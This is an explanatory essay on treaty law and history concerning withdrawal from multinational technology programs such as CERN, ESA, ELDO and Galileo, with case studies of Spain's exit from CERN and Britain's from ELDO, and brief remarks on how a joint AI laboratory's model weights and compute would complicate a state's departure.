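# Leaving or losing access to multinational technology programs: Galileo, CERN, ESA and the case of a joint AI laboratory

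## Ways a state can leave a joint program, and what it can lose

A multinational technology program is a project that several states fund and govern together, usually under a treaty, because it costs more than most of them would spend alone. The preamble to the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975) gives this reason for European space work, stating that the resources required "lie beyond the means of any single European country". States have used similar arrangements for particle accelerators, satellite systems and an experimental fusion reactor. A member may leave or lose access because it tires of the cost, stops paying, falls out with its partners, or quits another body on which its access depended. Its departure raises the questions of what it still owes, what it keeps and what it no longer receives.

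An AI laboratory owned by several states would raise the same questions, but some of its assets would be unusual. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Compute means the chips, data centers and machine time used to train and run a model. Hosted access means using a model over a network while the operator keeps the weights. A departing state could take a copy of the weights on a disk, but it would have to leave behind any data center in another country, and the operator could switch off its hosted access.

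### CERN, ESA, the EU and Galileo

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs a particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its *Member States* page lists 25 members, nearly all European.

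The European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites, launchers and other space systems, largely through contracts with industry. Its treaty entered into force in 1980, and Slovenia became its 23rd member in 2025. All members pay for a mandatory core, which includes the science program, but they may decline to join the optional programs.

The European Union (EU) is a political and economic union of 27 states, and its institutions can make laws that bind those states. In EU law, a third country is any state outside the EU. Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, a counterpart to the American GPS. Anyone with a receiver can use its open signal, but only authorized government users may use the Public Regulated Service (PRS), which is encrypted and resists jamming.

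ESA is separate from the EU. It describes itself as intergovernmental and the EU as supranational, with different members and rules. Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom belong to ESA but not to the EU. ESA designed and developed parts of Galileo, and the EU is putting almost €9 billion into their joint work between 2021 and 2027. A state can therefore leave the EU, remain a full member of ESA, and lose access to part of a system that ESA helped to build.

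### Four routes out

- Withdrawal is a state's own formal decision to end its membership. The ESA treaty calls it denunciation, and most treaty practice uses the two words interchangeably. Spain withdrew from CERN and later came back.
- Expulsion is a decision by the other members that a state ceases to be one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, removed Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
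- Exclusion is the loss of a service, contract or body of information because a state no longer has the status that the rules require. Britain lost its path to the PRS by leaving the EU, without ever resigning from a Galileo treaty.
- A non-member that takes part under a cooperation agreement can lose its place when the agreement ends. CERN's agreement with Russia ran out in 2024.

Expelling a state requires a vote and, at CERN and ESA, a failure by that state to meet its obligations. A state that has paid everything it owes can still be excluded if its status changes and it no longer qualifies under the program's rules.

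Cooperation without membership gives many scientists access to CERN, although their governments have no vote there. CERN (2025) counted 7,704 users of its facilities at the end of 2024 whose home institutes were in member states, and another 1,770 from countries with cooperation agreements. The United States, an observer, had 2,101, more than any member state.

### What a state can lose

Each member state of CERN and ESA has one vote in the organization's governing council, and it can lose that vote well before it leaves. A CERN member loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed what it owed for the current and preceding years combined. ESA's treaty sets a stricter limit of one year's contributions. In both organizations, a two-thirds majority of all members can let the state keep voting if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

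A state that leaves loses most of the money it has already paid in. The CERN Convention has no clause that refunds a departing member. If CERN were dissolved, any surplus would go to the states that were members at the time, in proportion to what they had paid, so a state that had left a year earlier would get nothing. New members must make a special contribution toward capital spending from before they joined, which reduces what existing members pay. If a founding member leaves, the remaining members therefore keep its share of the machine and can in effect charge the next entrant for it.

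The organization is a legal person and can own property itself, so a member has a seat on the council but no title to the facilities. Property is harder to settle when the departing member is a host state, with facilities on its territory. ESA's treaty protects the agency's assets from requisition or confiscation wherever they are, and it requires a departing host to compensate the agency for lost property unless the two sides make a special agreement.

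Many governments join mainly for the industrial contracts. ESA must give preference "to the fullest extent possible" to industry in its member states, and must let each state take part equitably, given what it pays. Companies in a country that leaves lose that preference. The country's citizens are also at a disadvantage for staff posts, because ESA recruits on qualifications but must consider whether jobs are adequately spread among members' nationals.

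The services and information a state can lose by leaving vary most from one program to the next. An ESA member may use the agency's facilities for its own projects, at its own cost and when they are available, and may obtain products from any program it helped to fund. ESA must also disclose to its members, free of charge, the inventions and technical data it owns, and a state that leaves may lose access to that data. CERN's results are public, so physicists in a former member state can still read them. A state loses most by leaving a program that keeps its product secret, as Galileo does with the PRS. A laboratory that kept its model weights secret would resemble Galileo more than CERN.

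### When the treaty has no exit clause

Most treaties include an exit clause. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, cites a random sample of 142 agreements in which 60 percent had one. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none, which is relevant if governments treat advanced AI as a security matter. When a treaty between states has no exit clause, the fallback rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. A parallel convention of 1986 has nearly the same rules for agreements between a state and an organization such as CERN. It had not entered into force when Helfer wrote, but lawyers widely regard it as reflecting customary law.

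Article 54 allows a party to leave by following the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the other parties consent. An attempt to leave that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

Article 56 covers treaties with no provision for ending or leaving them. A state may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that withdraws must give at least twelve months' notice.

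The drafters disagreed about which kinds of treaty imply such a right. Humphrey Waldock, who reported on the question to the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, thought that states could leave treaties for technical and scientific cooperation, and also treaties that found international organizations. His list divided the commission, which compromised on the vague wording of Article 56. States and organizations have not followed his view on treaties that found organizations. When Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, neither organization's treaty had an exit clause. The organizations treated them as inactive members, and according to Helfer the states soon returned and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, concludes that states have a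 broad right to leave treaties without exit clauses, except for those that found organizations or protect human rights. He also notes that the twelve-month notice rule did not codify existing customary law, and that states often make their notices effective at once. If a joint laboratory's treaty had no exit clause, the right to leave it would be disputed, since a departing state could cite Waldock's report and the other members could cite the UNESCO precedent.

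Under Article 70, a state has no further duty to perform the treaty from the date its withdrawal takes effect. But any "right, obligation or legal situation" that arose from carrying out the treaty before that date survives. The state therefore still owes unpaid contributions, remains responsible for earlier breaches, and keeps the rights it had already acquired. This works tolerably well for debts but is much less clear for knowledge. A state that lawfully received a technical file before withdrawing can probably keep it, but Article 70 does not settle whether the state may use the file for new purposes or is owed the corrected version.

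The parties can set their own rules for what happens after a state leaves, because Article 70 applies only where they have not agreed otherwise. Investment treaties often protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. Negotiators could use a similar clause to keep a state bound to secrecy after it leaves.

Three other default rules are relevant to these cases. Under Article 44, a state must leave the whole treaty or none of it unless the treaty provides otherwise, and CERN's treaty lets a member leave a single program. Under Article 60, the other parties can end the treaty with a state that has seriously breached it only if they all agree. CERN and ESA, by contrast, can expel a member for any failure to fulfil its obligations, by a vote of two-thirds of all members. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect,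 which is the easiest way back in. During Brexit, the Council of the EU argued that Britain could revoke its notice only if the European Council agreed unanimously, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Britain could do so alone.

### Helfer's design problem

States can write almost any exit rule they like, so the harder question is which one they should want. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, treats an exit clause as insurance, because governments sign treaties without knowing how their partners will behave or how circumstances will change. If they can leave easily when a deal turns bad, more of them will join, and they may accept deeper commitments. This is a reason for negotiators to make exit easy.

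Once the treaty is in force, however, a member that can leave easily may do so whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to leave to get its way. Partners who fear a departure have less reason to invest, even before anyone leaves. A state deciding whether to build a costly facility for a joint program will want to know that the others will still be paying for it in ten years. But if leaving is very hard, some states never sign, and others stay in and quietly break the rules. Helfer concludes that negotiators must set exit conditions strict enough to deter opportunists and loose enough to get signatures. He doubts that anyone can calibrate this precisely, and he gives no formula.

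States do use the threat of leaving. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, taking its funding with it, and rejoined each after the pressure had produced changes. Actual departures are uncommon but not extraordinary. Helfer counted 1,546 of them between 1945 and 2004 across 5,416 multilateral treaties. They seem to cluster, since only 191 of those treaties had ever lost a member this way, an average of about eight exits each.

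Few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten a fine, so Helfer looks to reputation, the loss of members' benefits and pressure from outside the treaty to explain what keeps members in when the clause itself does not. There is some evidence on reputation. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Averell Schmidt finds that a withdrawal reduces fellow members' ratification of agreements with the leaver by 7.9 percent over the next seven years. That loss is real but unlikely to stop a government with a strong reason to leave. In a technology program, the loss of benefits is probably a stronger deterrent, but a weak one if the leaver already has what it joined to get.

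A threat to leave is also stronger when it comes from a larger contributor. CERN's members owe about 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, of which the United Kingdom owes 185.7 million, or 15 percent, and Serbia owes 3.9 million. Each country has one vote and the same right to withdraw, but only a British notice of withdrawal would force the other members to rethink the budget.

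## Spain leaves CERN and returns

Spain gave notice to CERN in August 1968, left at the end of that year and rejoined in January 1983. It contributed only about 4.2 percent of the budget, and CERN could carry on without it. The Spanish government tried nearly every option open to a dissatisfied member: it bargained for lower dues, gave notice, suspended the notice, left, and years later negotiated a cheaper return.

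### Joining, and paying less than the full share

In April 1960 the president of CERN's Council asked the members whether they still held their 1956 view of a Spanish application. Eight had agreed by mid-June, according to CERN's *Spain joins*, and the only open question was the size of Spain's special contribution toward earlier capital spending. Spain paid 2.7 million Swiss francs, about the same as its first-year dues.

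Sources disagree on whether Spain joined CERN in 1961 or 1962. The CERN Council voted in December 1960 to admit Spain, and CERN counts it as a member from 1 January 1961. But a new member legally becomes a party to the Convention only when it deposits an instrument of accession, the formal document by which a state accepts a treaty, and Spain was slow to do this. *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023) gives 6 June 1962 as the date of entry into force, although Spain did not sign the instrument cited there until 10 August of that year.

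Spain had hardly any particle physicists when it joined CERN, and the physicist Pedro Pascual found it hard to understand why it had joined at all (Jarlskog 2003, *Particle physics is thriving in Spain*). The most likely reason is diplomacy. Roqué and Herrán (2013) argue in *An autarkic science* that Franco's dictatorship used physics to promote its international relations. Antoni Lloret, who led Spain's experimental group in the late 1960s, agreed in an interview that the regime wanted to join as many international organizations as it could (Roqué 2012, *Antoni Lloret Orriols*). He compared Spain to a member of a tennis club who never plays because he will not buy a racket.

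CERN set each member's dues by its national income, so Spain's rapid growth in the 1960s raised its dues while CERN's budget was also rising. The Council could lower a member's dues for "special circumstances" by a vote of two-thirds of all members. At Spain's request, it cut the country's dues by 50 percent for 1964, 35 percent for 1965 and 20 percent for 1966. Spain was supposed to spend the savings on laboratories at home so that it could make use of its membership.

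In September 1966 the government asked for another 35 percent reduction from 1967 onward. The finance committee refused, according to CERN's *Spain quits*, but Aguilar-Benitez records that the Council granted a 20 percent reduction for 1967 and kept it for 1968.

Even with the discounts, Spain's payments rose from 1.8 million francs in 1964 to 9.6 million in 1968. The money came from the budget of the Junta de Energía Nuclear (JEN), the nuclear energy board that also ran Spain's main experimental group. Each increase therefore left less money for the researchers who were meant to use CERN.

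CERN's management saw that Spain might withdraw, and around 1966 Bernard Gregory, the Director-General, persuaded Lloret to leave Paris and build up a research group at JEN. As Lloret remembered it, Gregory reasoned that without a laboratory able to work on CERN's experiments, Spain would get nothing out of CERN and so had little reason to stay.

### The notice, and the rule then in force

In the summer of 1968 Spain asked for a 50 percent reduction for the next five years and said it would otherwise leave at the end of the year. It sent letters on 8 August and 30 October. Before the year ended, it asked the Council to hold its notice "in suspense" while the government looked for a way to stay, but the government did not find one. On 2 June 1969 Spain wrote that its withdrawal would take effect retroactively from 31 December 1968, and the matter went to the Council later that month. This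 is probably why some accounts date the exit to 1969.

Under the current Convention, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice. If that rule had applied to Spain's letter of August 1968, Spain could not have left until 31 December 1969. Anyone who compares the current rule with the actual dates might conclude that the Council waived a year's notice.

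It did not need to, because in 1968 CERN was still using the original 1953 text of the clause. Under that text, notice given in the first nine months of a financial year took effect at the end of that year, and notice given in the last three months took effect at the end of the next. The August letter was therefore early enough for Spain to leave on 31 December 1968. With only the October letter, Spain would have remained a member, and kept paying, through 1969.

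Whether Spain could suspend its notice is more doubtful. If its request for a suspension in effect withdrew the notice, the letter of June 1969 was a new notice and Spain should have remained a member until the end of 1969. The CERN Convention had no rule on suspended notices, and the later Vienna Convention covers revoking a notice but not suspending one. The other members could have argued the point and asked for another year's dues, but they evidently did not pursue it, since CERN records the exit as of 31 December 1968.

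Yugoslavia had already left under the same clause. No member could give notice until the Convention had been in force for seven years, which meant 29 September 1961. Yugoslavia was struggling to pay its contributions and warned CERN informally in May. It gave formal notice on 29 September, as CERN's *Yugoslavia quits* records, and left at the end of the year. Had it given notice two days later, it would have missed the nine-month window and remained a member through 1962.

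In December 1967, before Spain gave notice, the CERN Council recommended that governments lengthen the shortest possible notice for withdrawal from three months to twelve. The change was part of a package of amendments meant mainly to let CERN run a second laboratory. Spain abstained, and the amendments came into force in January 1971, once every remaining member had accepted them.

CERN's amended text restricts leaving in a second way. The Council may set a minimum period for which members must take part in a program, and a limit on what the program may spend in that period. The minimum period also applies to withdrawal from CERN itself, so a state cannot leave the program early by quitting the organization.

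A member that simply stops paying risks expulsion instead. The expulsion clause is one sentence long. It does not list a member's obligations, require a warning or a hearing, or specify what the expelled state still owes.

### Cost, the new accelerator and El Escorial

The government's stated reason for leaving was money. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reported that Spain resigned because it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for the Super Proton Synchrotron. That can only be partly right, because in 1968 the machine was still a plan for a 300 GeV (gigaelectronvolt, a unit of particle energy) accelerator, about ten times as powerful as CERN's largest at the time. Europhysics News (1970) still described it as a proposal before the Council in October 1970.

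The Spanish government was worried because it expected its contribution to rise from 185 million pesetas in 1968 to 330 million in 1969, largely because of the new 300 GeV accelerator. Under the 1953 convention, however, members did not have to pay for activities outside the basic program. Britain refused to join the 300 GeV project in June 1968 but remained in CERN. Spain could have done the same and avoided much of the increase.

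CERN may also have offered the discount that Spain wanted. Roqué cites a letter to CERN from the French ambassador in Madrid. The ambassador wrote that the official answer to questions in the Cortes, Franco's parliament, left out CERN's agreement to cut Spain's dues by 50 percent. If he was right, Spain turned down roughly what it had asked for that summer, and cost alone cannot explain the decision. However, the evidence is one diplomat's letter, and CERN's short account of the exit does not mention such an agreement.

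The other common explanation is that Spain left because it lost the bid to host the accelerator. Governments expected a host country to gain prestige and industrial contracts, and nine of them offered a total of 22 sites. Spain pressed hardest for El Escorial, near Madrid. In 1967 a commission of several Spanish ministries advised the government to stay in CERN only if Spain won the bid. Regardless of the outcome, the finance ministry wanted to leave and JEN wanted to stay. The conditional policy probably hurt the bid, because Italy, a rival bidder, used it against Spain.

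The chronology does not quite fit a story of rejection, though. *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s…* (Pestre, 1992) traces the choice of site through the Council's minutes and letters. A panel of three senior delegates, all from countries without a bid, graded nine sites in December 1967. The French and Italian sites each came top in two of the three categories, and the Greek site came last in all three. Several governments attacked the grading, and the Council noted the report without discussing it. The Council had planned to vote on a shortlist of three, but in December 1968 the delegates were still arguing about how to hold the vote.

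CERN Library's *This month 50 years ago…* (2019) confirms that in April 1969 nobody yet knew which country would get the machine. Spain therefore gave notice before anyone had formally rejected El Escorial, although the site's chances were clearly poor after the panel's report, and Aguilar-Benitez remembers it as having missed the shortlist. CERN eventually put the machine next to its existing laboratory at Geneva, which took only two-thirds of the new money that a separate site would have required.

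Pestre found that CERN's leaders wanted to choose the site last, so that no government could threaten to drop out because its own site had lost. The delay did not help with Spain, which had made its membership of CERN, as well as its part in the new project, depend on the choice of site.

Cost and the failing bid together explain the exit better than either does alone. The finance ministry disliked the bill from the start. JEN could justify the expense as long as a huge construction project near Madrid seemed possible, but by the summer of 1968 that justification was weakening. JEN had few other arguments, because Spanish industry won little work from CERN and Spain still had no established research group there. Aguilar-Benitez calls the El Escorial affair "probably a risky alibi", and on this evidence he seems right that it gave the government as much an excuse as a reason to leave.

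Roqué, who has read CERN's files, thinks the Spanish government cared about staying for most of the decade, when its delegates fought hard for lower dues, but no longer did by the end. Some Spanish physicists have said it never really cared. JEN's president, the admiral José María Otero Navascués, went on fighting into the last months. He organized a press campaign, and Lloret says Otero even used him to get the case for CERN into an opposition magazine.

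### The physicists keep working

The exit broke up an experimental group that was about two years old. Lloret resigned and moved to Strasbourg. His colleagues Salomé de Unamuno and Bruno Escoubés also left JEN, and some of the doctoral students Spain had sent to CERN stayed there or went to other laboratories. Theorists suffered much less because they did not need an accelerator. In Madrid a handful of people, most of them doctoral students, kept working with data from CERN, and two physicists from Valencia joined them.

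They could do this because particle physicists then recorded their experiments on film. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and cameras photograph the trails. If a partner at CERN shared the film, a group far from Geneva could measure it on its own scanning tables, even if its country was not a member.

That partner was a CERN group under the French physicist Lucien Montanet. Aguilar-Benitez, one of the students abroad, considers Montanet's support "of paramount importance" for the survival of the Madrid team. Lloret disagreed, telling Roqué that Montanet had little standing and had acted as an opportunist, playing the good Samaritan to those who stayed. The two men had fallen out over Lloret's departure, and Lloret was speaking more than forty years later, so his account deserves some caution.

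The Spanish group continued its work after Spain left CERN. Juan Antonio Rubio returned to Madrid from CERN in 1971, and Manuel Aguilar returned the next year from Brookhaven, an American laboratory. The group worked with CERN physicists on an experiment in CERN's two-meter bubble chamber, which a CERN committee approved in 1973. At Montanet's suggestion, the Spaniards also began holding a yearly winter meeting, to which they invited leading foreign physicists. The first meeting had 36 participants. By the end of the 1970s, the Spaniards were joining experiments on a newer CERN detector, the European Hybrid Spectrometer.

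CERN's scientists gave this help by choice. Spain had no vote, and nothing in the Convention gave its physicists a right to the film. It is unclear whether Spain could have kept a formal link as an observer. Roqué says the government toyed with the idea and that CERN seems to have disliked it, but some of the physicists recalled that Spain refused observer status even though it would have cost nothing.

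By leaving CERN, Spain also missed a chance to build up its experimental groups while its universities were expanding quickly. Jarlskog points out that this rapid expansion had ended by 1983. Because Spanish universities create posts to match teaching needs, the new groups could not hire enough people to play a full part in large collaborations.

### The return, and more late payments

Spanish physicists began planning a return at a meeting in Sigüenza in 1981. Spain applied in February 1982, and by June the Council had agreed to readmit it from January 1983. The old objection about cost had weakened, because CERN expected its budget to stay flat after inflation for four years, even while it built its next big machine. Spain would also pay only 30 percent of its normal contribution at first, with the share rising to 83 percent over six years.

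Spain had left CERN by letter, but the Convention requires a unanimous vote of the members to admit a state, so any one of them could have blocked its return. The Convention's clause on special contributions applies to every state that becomes a party after 1954, with no exception for former members, so a returning state can face a second entry payment, including for machines it helped to fund the first time. The Council sets the amount by a two-thirds vote and can choose to keep it low.

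This time the government also funded particle physics at home. CERN's *Spain rejoins* dates a special national program for the field to 1983, the year of the return, and the program's successor still provides most of the field's funding in Spain. A European committee of particle physicists that visited that year warned that building an experimental community would take time and dedication. By 2003, according to Jarlskog, Spain had about 270 experimental particle physicists and 150 theorists. The national program probably contributed as much to this as membership did, since eight years of membership without such a program in the 1960s had produced so little.

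Spain still had trouble paying. It fell behind in 1992 and 1993, and in 1994 it asked for its contribution to be cut by an average of 23 percent over five years. The Council agreed, but on stricter terms than in the 1960s, which required Spain to pay the difference back between 1996 and 1999. Spain fell behind again in 2011 and 2012, and by November 2012 it owed 137 million francs. Aguilar-Benitez listed these problems for an audience of Spanish physicists and drew the "obvious conclusion" that Spain "is not the most reliable partner".

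Spain probably kept its vote in 2012, because its arrears were still under the two-year limit. At the rate of its 2023 contribution, 85.3 million francs, the debt equalled about a year and seven months of dues. The other members did not expel Spain on either occasion. They had good reason to be patient, because a member in arrears can still pay, and expelling Spain would have shifted its share of future costs onto them.

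Britain bargained from a much stronger position. It supplied about a quarter of CERN's budget in the 1960s, and when it refused to join the 300 GeV project in 1968, the planners had to look for savings of 20 to 30 percent. In the 1980s it considered leaving CERN altogether, but it stayed. Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* reported that the government's science advisers had written privately to Kenneth Baker, the education secretary, to say they would have to recommend withdrawal at some point unless Britain's contribution fell substantially.

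### What a leaver owes for pensions

The Convention has rules for when a member may leave, but none for settling that member's accounts with CERN afterward. The largest item would be staff pensions and health insurance, which CERN runs itself. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal* puts the liabilities at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health, together roughly eight years of contributions from all members at the 2026 level.

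CERN began to study a pension guarantee only in 1976, well after Yugoslavia and Spain had left. In 1986 the Council guaranteed the pensions that staff had already earned, and this guarantee lasts until the last beneficiary's rights expire. Since January 2023 CERN has given a similar guarantee for health insurance. Neither guarantee specifies who pays if a member leaves.

The management addressed that question in December 2012, in a paper to the Council on members' obligations if they withdraw. According to the Staff Association's summary, the principle is that members' contributions must cover all of CERN's liabilities, including the long-term cost of keeping the pension and health schemes in balance. But the principle includes no formula for a departing state's share and leaves open whether a former member owes a share at all.

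CERN could argue that a departing state still owes money for staff pensions. The staff earned those pensions while the state was a member and had a vote on the budget, and under the Vienna Convention's default rule, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose before it took effect. If the amount were split by budget share, the United Kingdom, at 15 percent, would owe about 1.5 billion francs.

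The departing state could reply that the debt belongs to CERN, which is a separate legal person, and that a member only has to pay the contributions the Council assesses during its membership. The dissolution clause supports this argument because it requires only the states that are members when CERN closes to cover any deficit, in proportion to their contributions for that year. ESA's convention, written two decades later, has fuller provisions on a departing member's debts.

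Under the current CERN text, a departing state probably has the stronger argument. That could matter a great deal if members came to doubt CERN's future. Each departure would leave fewer states to cover any deficit when CERN closed, so a government that expected others to leave would have a reason to give notice first.

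## The European Space Agency's rules for leaving

ESA's Convention covers a departing member's debts, property and remaining rights, while CERN's clause covers little more than the date of departure. ESA's drafters could learn from the recent failure of the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), one of the agency's two predecessors. ELDO spent much of the 1960s trying to build a rocket to launch satellites while the country that supplied the first stage looked for a way to leave.

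### Britain and the ELDO rocket

According to Darling's *ELDO (European Launcher Development Organisation)*, the British government canceled its Blue Streak missile in April 1960 and then offered it to its neighbors as the first stage of a joint rocket. The rocket was called Europa, and ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014) lists its three stages as Blue Streak, the French Coralie and the German Astris. Italy was to build the test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands supplied ground equipment, and Australia provided the launch range. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi warned in 1961 that stages from different countries would be hard to match and that disputes would follow if they did not fit.

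ELDO's treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation…* (1964), set strict limits on when members could leave. No member could give notice until the treaty had been in force for five years, at the end of February 1969, or withdraw before the end of any program it had agreed to join. A member could stay out of a later program by declaring itself "not interested".

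Britain threatened to leave ELDO anyway. In April 1966 its minister, Fred Mulley, told the other governments that the estimated cost had more than doubled and that the rocket would be obsolescent by the time it was ready. Britain had by then spent almost £100 million on the first stage, double what all its partners together had spent on ELDO (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*).

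The exit clause gave Britain no right to leave, but the voting rules let it stop the work by blocking the rocket's annual budget. Approval required the votes of members that paid at least 85 percent of the contributions, and Britain paid 38.79 percent. The large states had demanded that threshold in 1961, and it left the small ones unable to hold down spending by voting. Britain's partners made concessions, and according to a written answer in Hansard (1968), the record of Parliament's proceedings, its rate was down to 27 percent by May 1968, which was still enough to block a budget.

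In April 1968 Tony Benn, the minister of technology, announced that Britain would make no new commitments to ELDO beyond the program that ended in 1971. In the debate (Hansard, 1968), Woodrow Wyatt, a member of Benn's own party, objected that Britain would have spent £135 million on Blue Streak and related work by 1971 and was about to waste it to save £10 million a year. Benn answered that a program that could not pay its way even with its development costs written off did not deserve more money.

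France wanted Britain to commit for the long term, and Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands wanted at least a guaranteed supply of first stages. In November 1968 Britain promised to supply Blue Streak or its components to ELDO, its members and its former members for peaceful purposes until at least 1976. The promise applied only if the supply cost the British government nothing extra and the orders arrived in time. According to Krige and Russo, the promise reassured the partners for the near term but also persuaded them that they needed a successor rocket without a British stage.

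Britain withdrew from ELDO's program before it left the organization. In March 1969 J. P. W. Mallalieu, a junior minister, told Parliament that ELDO's latest plan differed so much from the one agreed in 1966 that it counted as a "further programme". He said Britain had therefore declared itself not interested and owed nothing toward it. This interpretation was convenient for Britain, and Mallalieu also admitted that Britain and Italy had not resolved their differences with the other members (Hansard, 1969). By then ELDO was operating on month-to-month budgets.

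Britain formally left more than three years later. It gave notice on 26 September 1972 and departed on 1 January 1973, according to UK Parliament's treaty record. ELDO's treaty had the same nine-month window as CERN's original clause, and Britain gave notice four days before the deadline. Little of ELDO's program remained by then. Darling recounts that France and Germany had paid for about 90 percent of Europa-2, the last version of the rocket. It failed in November 1971, and ELDO then gave it up.

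Britain's reluctance was only one cause of Europa's failure, since the costs and delays came first. But the strict exit clause had kept Britain in ELDO without making it a willing partner. Governments had already responded to this problem at a conference in Bonn in November 1968. According to Benn's report in Hansard (1968), they agreed that countries need take part in future launcher programs only if they wished to. ESA's optional programs apply the same principle.

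### Article XXIV, step by step

Members have been free to denounce the ESA Convention since October 1986, six years after it entered into force. New members have no separate waiting period, so they can give notice as soon as they join.

To leave ESA, a state notifies the French government, which informs the other members and ESA's Director General. The state's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gave notice. ESA's financial year is the calendar year, so notices dated 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2027 would both take effect on 31 December 2028. The notice period therefore ranges from 12 to 24 months and is shortest when a state gives notice at the end of December.

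A departing state must keep paying its share of the bills for contracts that ESA signed under the budget of the notice year or earlier budgets. Permission to sign contracts is called contract authority, and the money for the bills, which may fall due years later, is called payment appropriations. Suppose a state gives notice in 2027, and in the same year ESA signs a satellite contract with payments running to 2032. The state leaves at the end of 2028 but owes its share of every payment through 2032.

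Article XXIV seems to leave a gap in the final year. In 2028 the departing state is still a member and pays that year's contribution, but the article does not mention later bills for contracts that ESA signs under the 2028 budget, so the remaining members apparently have to cover them. Those members have some warning of the departure and could hold back new contracts until it is complete. The article also does not bind the state to ESA's longer funding plans. Members agree unanimously on the resources for the mandatory activities five years ahead, but a departing state owes money only for actual contracts.

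A host state that leaves ESA must compensate it for lost property unless a special agreement lets ESA go on using the site. That agreement must determine how far the Convention still applies there.

How much a departing host country would owe ESA depends on who owns the site, as a 1974 dispute shows. ESA's other predecessor, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), needed a control station for a communications satellite. It could build and own one at Redu in Belgium, or contract to use one at Fucino in Italy that the company Telespazio would own and operate. Belgium insisted that ESRO's ownership was of "capital importance", but the Council chose Fucino, which was cheaper. If Belgium had won and later left ESA, it would have had to compensate the agency for losing the station. If Italy left, ESA would have no such claim over Fucino and would have to rely on its contract with Telespazio.

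The departing state and ESA must also agree on any additional obligations. The Convention sets no special majority for ESA's approval, so a simple majority in the Council is enough. The departing state keeps its vote during its notice period, so it can vote on the terms ESA will offer it.

Under the last sentence of Article XXIV, a departing state keeps "the rights it has acquired" up to the date it leaves. The Convention does not define these rights.

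### Expulsion, dissolution and return

Expelling a member under Article XVIII requires a two-thirds vote, currently 16 of the 23 members. If the state facing expulsion has already lost its vote because of unpaid contributions, it is not counted and 15 votes are enough. Article XXIV then applies to the expelled state as it would to one that left by choice. The state owes its share of signed contracts and must compensate ESA for lost property, but it keeps its acquired rights.

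Those rights do not include a share of ESA's assets. Like CERN's dissolution clause, Article XXV divides any surplus or deficit only among the states that are members when the agency closes. ESA dissolves automatically if it falls below five members, so in a collapse the last few states would have the same reason as CERN's members to leave before the others. At ESA, though, states that left early would still be liable for contracts already signed.

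A former member needs a unanimous vote to rejoin. Under Article XIII, a joining state that never belonged to ESRO or ELDO must also make a special payment related to the value of ESA's assets. Britain, France or Sweden could therefore leave and return without this payment, but Poland and Finland would have to make it, even for assets that their own earlier contributions had helped to buy.

### Leaving an optional program

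A state can leave one program and stay in ESA under conditions set by Annex III, so most disagreements over money need not lead to withdrawal from the agency under Article XXIV. The consolidated text in ESA (2010) shows that members left these conditions unchanged when they rewrote the agency's financial annex in 2009.

Once the Council accepts an optional program, a state has three months to declare itself not interested in taking part. The remaining states then write a Declaration, which sets out the phases, the expected cost (the "financial envelope"), each state's share and the first binding commitment. A state that cannot accept the Declaration by the deadline drops out.

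After that, leaving is harder. A new phase needs the votes of two-thirds of the participants, and those states must also pay two-thirds of the contributions. If the vote passes, the states that opposed the new phase have to stay. If it fails, the states that want to continue can do so and the others may leave. In 1968 Britain had wanted every new stage of the satellite program to require unanimity, but its partners objected that one country could then halt the work.

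Any participant may also withdraw if the estimated cost rises more than 20 percent above the envelope for reasons other than changes in price levels. The drafters took this rule from ESRO, which had put it into its telecommunications program in 1973. ELDO's members had agreed only to discuss what to do if their rocket cost more than £70 million. By December 1965 the estimate was £120 million, an increase of about 71 percent. Under ESA's rule, Britain could probably have left the rocket program then without a political crisis.

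The limit permits larger cost increases than it appears to, because participants reassess the cost at the end of the project definition phase and Annex III allows them to measure later overruns against the revised envelope. On that reading, a program's cost could rise from €1 billion to €1.2 billion at the reassessment and then to €1.44 billion without anyone gaining the right to leave.

Suppose a state has a 10 percent share of a program with an envelope of €1 billion, and the cost estimate rises to €1.25 billion for technical reasons. Because the overrun is 25 percent, the state may withdraw. If the participants have approved €600 million of contract authority for the current phase and paid €450 million of it, the state has paid €45 million and still owes €15 million, its share of the remaining €150 million. Its total payment is €60 million, compared with €125 million if it had stayed to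 the end.

The participants can protect themselves against this by agreeing unanimously, in the original Declaration, that a departing state must pay its full share of the initial envelope. The state would then pay €100 million. In either case, the other participants must cover the rest or shrink the program.

| The state's choice | It pays in total | The others pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stay to completion | €125 million | €1,125 million |
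| Leave under the ordinary rule | €60 million | €1,190 million |
| Leave under a full-share Declaration | €100 million | €1,150 million |

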